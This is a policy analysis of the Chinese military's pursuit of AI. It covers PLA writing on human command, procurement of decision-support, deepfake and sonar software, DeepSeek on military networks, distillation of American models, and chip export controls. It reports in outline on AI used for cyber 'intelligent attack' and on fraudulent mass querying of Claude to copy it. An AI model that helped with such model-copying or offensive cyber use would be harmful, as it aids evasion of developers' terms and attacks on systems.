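The two positions are closer than they seem. Suppose software produces a complete plan and a general has thirty seconds to approve it. He has the final authority that PLA Daily promises and bears the blame if the plan fails, but the software has made nearly all the decisions.

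TRADOC's claim therefore overstates what the PLA has publicly endorsed. It may still accurately describe what some leaders want, and the phrase "machine-driven guidance" could include cases where a commander approves the result.

### The purges and the appeal of AI

The best argument for TRADOC's suspicion is that Xi has been removing his own commanders. The current wave of purges began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) calls the campaign unprecedented. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its top operational planner. That left the commission, which normally has seven members, with only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline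 officer who has never commanded troops in the field.

Lim connects the purges with the PLA's enthusiasm for AI. In Lim's account, Xi does not trust his commanders, so software that sorts information and proposes options looks like a way to rely on them less. The argument builds on a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul inferred from purchase requests that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

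Lim doubts that this would work. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to report good news. Suppose ten brigades each claim that 90 of their 100 vehicles are ready when only 60 are. Software would then plan an attack with 900 vehicles when only 600 were ready. An experienced staff officer might know which brigade commanders exaggerate, but the software couldn't account for this unless somebody dared to record it. Lim acknowledges that targeting software using radar and satellite images is much less exposed to this problem.

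His search found about 340 articles that link AI to training data or data quality, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The newspaper also covers false reporting, and the term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. But he found no article that linked bad data for the PLA's AI to pressure inside the PLA to misreport. The Commission knows that units lie, and rules it issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results".

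Lim's explanation of the silence is plausible, since no officer could safely write in the Commission's newspaper that Xi's purges were spoiling the data. But he accepts that open sources can't show whether officers have missed the connection or just can't write about it publicly. They might be discussing it in classified meetings.

The link between the purges and AI is harder to establish than the risk of bad data. Xi called for military intelligentization in 2017, almost six years before the current purges began, and PLA theorists had wanted it before then. Distrust of officers may have made AI more attractive, but it can't be the main reason the programme exists. The counts of newspaper articles also can't show what Xi's motives were.

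Lim also argues that replacing commanders with AI would go against the PLA's own stated position. But PLA Daily belongs to the Commission that Xi chairs, and he could use the newspaper to start preparing officers to accept decisions by machine if he wanted them to. The articles may show that Xi shares the official view of human command, or that he finds it useful to reassure the officers he has left.

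### Fears of an accidental war

PLA writers have worried about where competition over military AI could lead. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei described this competition as a "prisoner's dilemma" in PLA Daily on 7 May 2020. They wrote that AI was not yet reliable, but that countries would take risks with it anyway because no great power would dare fall behind.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other side does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose each country scores 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 1 if it alone holds back. Racing scores higher whether the other country holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1), so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

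The conclusion depends on the reward of 4 for racing alone. If unreliable AI causes enough accidents to cut that reward to 2.5, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. Each side then mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back, which talks can provide. The writers in Bresnick's sample expect untrustworthy systems to be less useful in war as well as more dangerous, which is a reason to think the reward could be lower. They still want China to build military AI because they see it as the PLA's best chance of winning.

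Xu and Yang also described how a crisis could escalate. AI could quickly identify targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and plan strikes on them. The other side would have less time to respond, so both sides would be more tempted to strike first. An unmanned vehicle on a reconnaissance mission might also look like the start of an attack.

Most of the scholars whom Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could harm strategic stability, and some feared attacks on nuclear command systems. His search terms probably inflated that share, because they included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and people who write about AI and strategic stability are usually worried. (His appendix also lists searches for "nuclear weapons" but prints the Chinese word for "deterrence" beside them, so it is unclear which term he searched for.) The fear does exist, though, since Xu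 and Yang expressed it in the military's own newspaper.

Chinese experts' fears don't necessarily make the PLA careful. Bresnick described growing Chinese risk-taking at sea, in the air and in space, and a reluctance to manage military crises with the United States, according to a summary of his article by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where he works.

### Talks with Washington

Bresnick suggested in 2024 that the Chinese and American governments discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, standards for testing military AI, and measures to build confidence. He thought binding agreements were unlikely. Testing looks like a good place to start, because each country benefits if the other's weapons don't go off by accident. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

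China and the United States resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the meeting their first AI dialogue under that process, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A channel could help with the misunderstandings that Xu and Yang feared, but only if someone responds before the software acts.

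Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

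China gives up little by making this promise, since PLA Daily has published much the same one for its officers since at least 2018. The promise would also be very hard to verify, because an American inspector could look at a Chinese command system and still not know whether the person approving a strike had read the plan. The word "major" leaves missile defence and most tactical fighting open to automation, and the general with thirty seconds to approve a plan would satisfy the agreement. It is still useful that both leaders have accepted the principle, because their officials can now argue about what counts as human involvement.

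### What censored writing can reveal

Published Chinese military writing is better evidence of problems than of solutions. An officer gains little by inventing a shortage of data, while praise for a new system may be true, exaggerated or required. Complaints can still mislead, since many authors have no access to secret programmes and those who do can't write about them. Bresnick warns that censors may remove whole publications and that authors censor themselves, so complaints could become rarer because the PLA had fixed a problem or because writers had become more afraid to mention it.

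PLA Daily is useful for tracking what the Commission will allow in public, because nothing appears there without authorization. It can't show how well a weapon works, what officers privately believe or what Xi would do in a war. A change in a position the newspaper has repeated for years would be more informative than further articles repeating it. For example, if it began publishing arguments that commanders should defer to machines, someone senior would have had to approve them.

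## What the PLA is buying and what it means for competition with the United States

When a PLA unit wants new software, it publishes a request for proposal (RFP), which describes the product and invites bids, and often a later notice naming the winner. These documents are better evidence of what the PLA wants than articles in PLA Daily, because the unit intends to spend money and gains little by asking for something it doesn't need. CSET published its first study of such records in 2021 and found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 records from 2020.

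### Who sells AI to the PLA

Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The difference from the earlier study's 343 doesn't measure growth, because the newer study covers two years and used a language model to help find the notices.

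Civilian companies win contracts, but usually only a few each. Of the 1,560 organizations that won any, 338 won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were private vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The private vendors won 764 contracts in total, more than the state-owned firms or the research institutes, but only about three each. Most of the biggest winners still came from the old defence industry. Of the top 15, 11 were state-owned firms or defence research institutes, including China Electronics Technology Group, which flew the 119-drone swarm in 2017. The "private" label depends on companies' own disclosures, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

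The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so these contracts account for at most roughly a thousandth of that spending. The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent, although the study gives 16. Spending on secret contracts may have grown much faster.

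### What the PLA asks for

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul studied more than 9,000 RFPs from the same two years. They translated the documents with a language model, then read a large share themselves.

Many of the requests are for decision support systems. Some units wanted software that would read news, social media and business data to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Others wanted tools for tactical decisions, such as a system that would match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA is therefore trying to buy at least parts of the "command brain" and the drone forces that its theorists describe.

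Software that forecasts crises from public data could also make them worse. Suppose Washington sends an aircraft carrier toward Taiwan as a limited warning and privately tells Beijing so. A system that uses only public sources would pick up the carrier and a wave of angry posts but not the private message. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the United States may need new ways to signal to China if Beijing relies on such systems.

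At sea, the PLA wants software that combines data from several sensors to find and track ships. It also wants to learn normal traffic patterns from the identity signals that most ships broadcast, so it can spot unusual movements. To help find submarines, units asked for software that recognizes targets in sonar data, and for models of underwater noise, temperature and salinity. Sound bends as it passes between layers of warmer and colder water, so a submarine can hide below a layer. A sonar crew can use a good map of the layers to work out where to listen. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could be very important in a war over Taiwan.

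The deepfake requests are unusually explicit. One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library" and put faces from it into other videos. Another wanted software to detect such fakes. A third request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so some of the technology for the cognitive domain may be aimed at people inside China.

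Much of the rest is ordinary security equipment. PLA units asked for facial recognition gates and licence plate readers for their bases, and software to check phones for signs of gambling. One unit requested more than 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. The number of "AI-related" requests is therefore a poor measure of how close the PLA is to intelligentized warfare.

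Most of the contracts have fairly small budgets, and many are due only three to six months after signing. Probasco and colleagues infer from this that the PLA is trying many prototypes quickly and expects some to fail. That is probably right for the more ambitious software. But three months is also a normal deadline for installing cameras or a finished commercial product, so short deadlines alone don't prove that a unit is experimenting. Many notices also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

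The records contain no classified programmes, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. An RFP doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether soldiers use it. The researchers did not count requests by task, so their study doesn't show whether the PLA cares more about faster decisions or about influencing the enemy's mind. Some of the wording is also ambiguous. For example, 目标检测 can mean finding a target to attack, but it is also the ordinary term for detecting objects in images. Outsiders can't easily check how the researchers interpreted such wording, because the RFPs are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

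Some of the missing weapons appeared in Beijing's Victory Day parade in September 2025. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul that Lim drew on, lists unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous jets meant to fly alongside piloted aircraft. The parade showed that the PLA has built these machines, or at least convincing models of them, but not how they behave when an enemy jams their radio links.

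### Language models on military networks

Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A PLA unit can therefore use a leading commercial model on a network with no internet connection, without the developer's help.

In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors, which matters for the American debate over chips.

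Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology praised DeepSeek for needing little computing power. Officers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy were more doubtful. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they thought the R1 model was too large for small drones and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, so either the officers or Jamestown's summary of their work is wrong.

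*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) gives more examples of PLA requests for proposals. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, question answering and analyzing flight paths. Another wanted it to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third request was for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on a DeepSeek-powered system. McFaul and Bresnick also announced a full study of the PLA's language model purchases, but CSET had not listed it among its new reports by October 2026.

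Two committees of the US House of Representatives published further records in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the earliest was an October 2024 notice for models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to run on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it wanted four families of Chinese models to run on an internal network and help develop software and AI agents. If the PLA can switch between models this easily, American sanctions on any one developer would do little to limit its access to AI.

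The committees also cited a notice for a cyber range, a network where soldiers practise attack and defence, in which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a unit in Anhui, so both sources may be describing the same project. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

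The committees' Republican chairmen have a political aim: they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. Their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, compares the models to Huawei's telephone equipment and accuses Beijing of using "stolen intelligence". The notices are still useful evidence, because CSET and Jamestown independently found similar ones. The report's claim about Zhipu is weaker. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August, and the committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

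### Learning from American models

Some PLA researchers have also used American models directly. In distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model gains some of the large one's abilities at much lower cost, and its owner can run it privately. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but American developers object when competitors use it to copy their models in breach of the terms of use.

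*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, reviews more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. In the clearest case, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 wanted software that could summarize military computer code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and used these to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as a military intelligence and cyber warfare unit, while Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force.

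Not all of the 80 documents describe copying from American companies. In one, researchers shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could keep analysing video after losing contact with its operators. In another, they fitted a target recognition model onto tactical hardware for a simulated operation at sea. Both look like ordinary engineering, and Reuters does not identify an American model as the source in either case.

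GPT-3.5 was also an old model when the paper appeared in 2025. Cheung, who analysed more than 60 of the papers, says publication usually takes one to two years, so the PLA may since have done the same with much better models. Still, he calls distillation's role in China's AI industry important but "not decisive". Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, says that distillation transfers selected capabilities and that a distilled model remains less capable than the frontier model it learned from (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026).

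Commercial copying happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic alleged in June 2026 that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so such copying is hard to spot one account at a time. If the allegation is true, the PLA could benefit without copying anything itself, by downloading the Qwen models that Alibaba releases. China rejects such American accusations as AI "hegemonism" and says American companies have done similar things.

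### Would tighter chip limits help?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the purchase records justify tighter limits on the advanced chips China can buy. They count hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, one unit asked for time on a supercomputer whose owner could supply Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which American export rules restrict, to help it model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

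The direct purchases are the weaker part of the case. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and export rules are unlikely to stop every purchase that small. A company training a leading model needs thousands of chips, which are much harder to obtain secretly. McFaul and Bresnick's stronger argument is that the PLA uses models from commercial developers, so anything that slows those developers eventually slows the PLA too. The question is more urgent because Chinese language models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024, according to a Pentagon report quoted by DefenseScoop (2025).

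Distillation weakens this argument. Export controls restrict hardware, but a Chinese developer can learn from an American model over the internet, as TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* points out. CNAS adds that the American company's computers generate the training data, which frees Chinese developers' scarce chips for other uses. Still, the developer needs chips to train the smaller model and run it for millions of users. It also needs a better model to copy, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

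Chinese chips are another way around the limits. Many PLA notices require domestic technology, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Yet PLA units keep asking for American chips, which suggests that Chinese substitutes are still worse or harder to use for some work, though some engineers may just prefer the tools they know.

The number of suppliers makes enforcement even harder. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private vendors and research institutes in their data were not under American sanctions. If the United States blacklists one small software company, the PLA can hire another, and blacklisting all of them would disrupt a lot of harmless trade and research.

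Chips also may not be what the PLA lacks most. More of them would not solve most of the problems that the Chinese authors in Bresnick's survey complained about. Cyber operations are an exception, because a better model can directly find and exploit more software flaws. The House chairmen write that in September 2026 an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable at building cyber exploits to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu achieved this while on a US trade blacklist. The restrictions may have delayed it, but they did not stop it, and five months is a short lead.

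In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to export its H200 chips to China under licence. But members of Congress wanted tighter controls on chips and related technology, and by April 2026 they had proposed dozens of measures, though they had not passed them. In September, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET wrote that large-scale smuggling was undermining the existing controls, and studied whether regulators could verify where chips are. Better enforcement seems more useful than banning more chips, at least while large shipments still get through.

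### Should the US military speed up?

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul also want the US military to adopt AI faster. They argue that it still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but that slow purchasing could waste this lead by keeping the best American models off commanders' networks. The 2026 defence authorization act included measures to reduce delays, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach" to whatever blocks the use of AI. As of March 2026, however, the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, effectively barring one of the leading American developers from government work. The three researchers considered that a serious mistake.

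Speed also has risks. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of military AI, and Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions involving it. *China's AI Arsenal* says that engineers still have to make these systems more reliable, transparent and secure before commanders can trust them. Much of the delay also has little to do with AI. Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concluded in a July 2026 CSET report that access to data is critical to wider use of AI in military planning and operations. Buying more models won't solve that problem, which the PLA's own writers would recognize.

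The case for urgency is weakest where it treats Chinese requests as capabilities. *China's AI Arsenal* asserts that the PLA "is delivering" and cites its development of drone swarms as an example. But in the wish list study, published a month earlier, the same three researchers wrote that they could not tell how far the PLA was succeeding in adopting the technology. Their evidence better supports the more cautious statement. A larger repeat order for a system from a unit that had tested it would be much stronger evidence than another first request.

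Even a working system may not bring much advantage. Andrew Lohn of CSET argued in September 2026 that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless a country knows how to turn AI into victory. His argument applies to both the United States and China.

Dismissing the requests would be just as wrong, because the PLA can learn from prototypes that fail, and secret programmes may be well ahead of anything in public notices. The researchers' proposals for better training and for ways to detect deception make sense even if most Chinese projects fail. But a decision to field autonomous weapons sooner, or to test them less, needs stronger evidence than procurement requests.

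The American Third Offset strategy helped persuade PLA analysts to pursue military AI, and some of the PLA's current procurement requests closely resemble an American programme to connect the sensors and weapons of all the US armed services. If the United States treats those requests as proof of what the PLA can do, each country will be competing partly against the other's plans rather than its actual capabilities.
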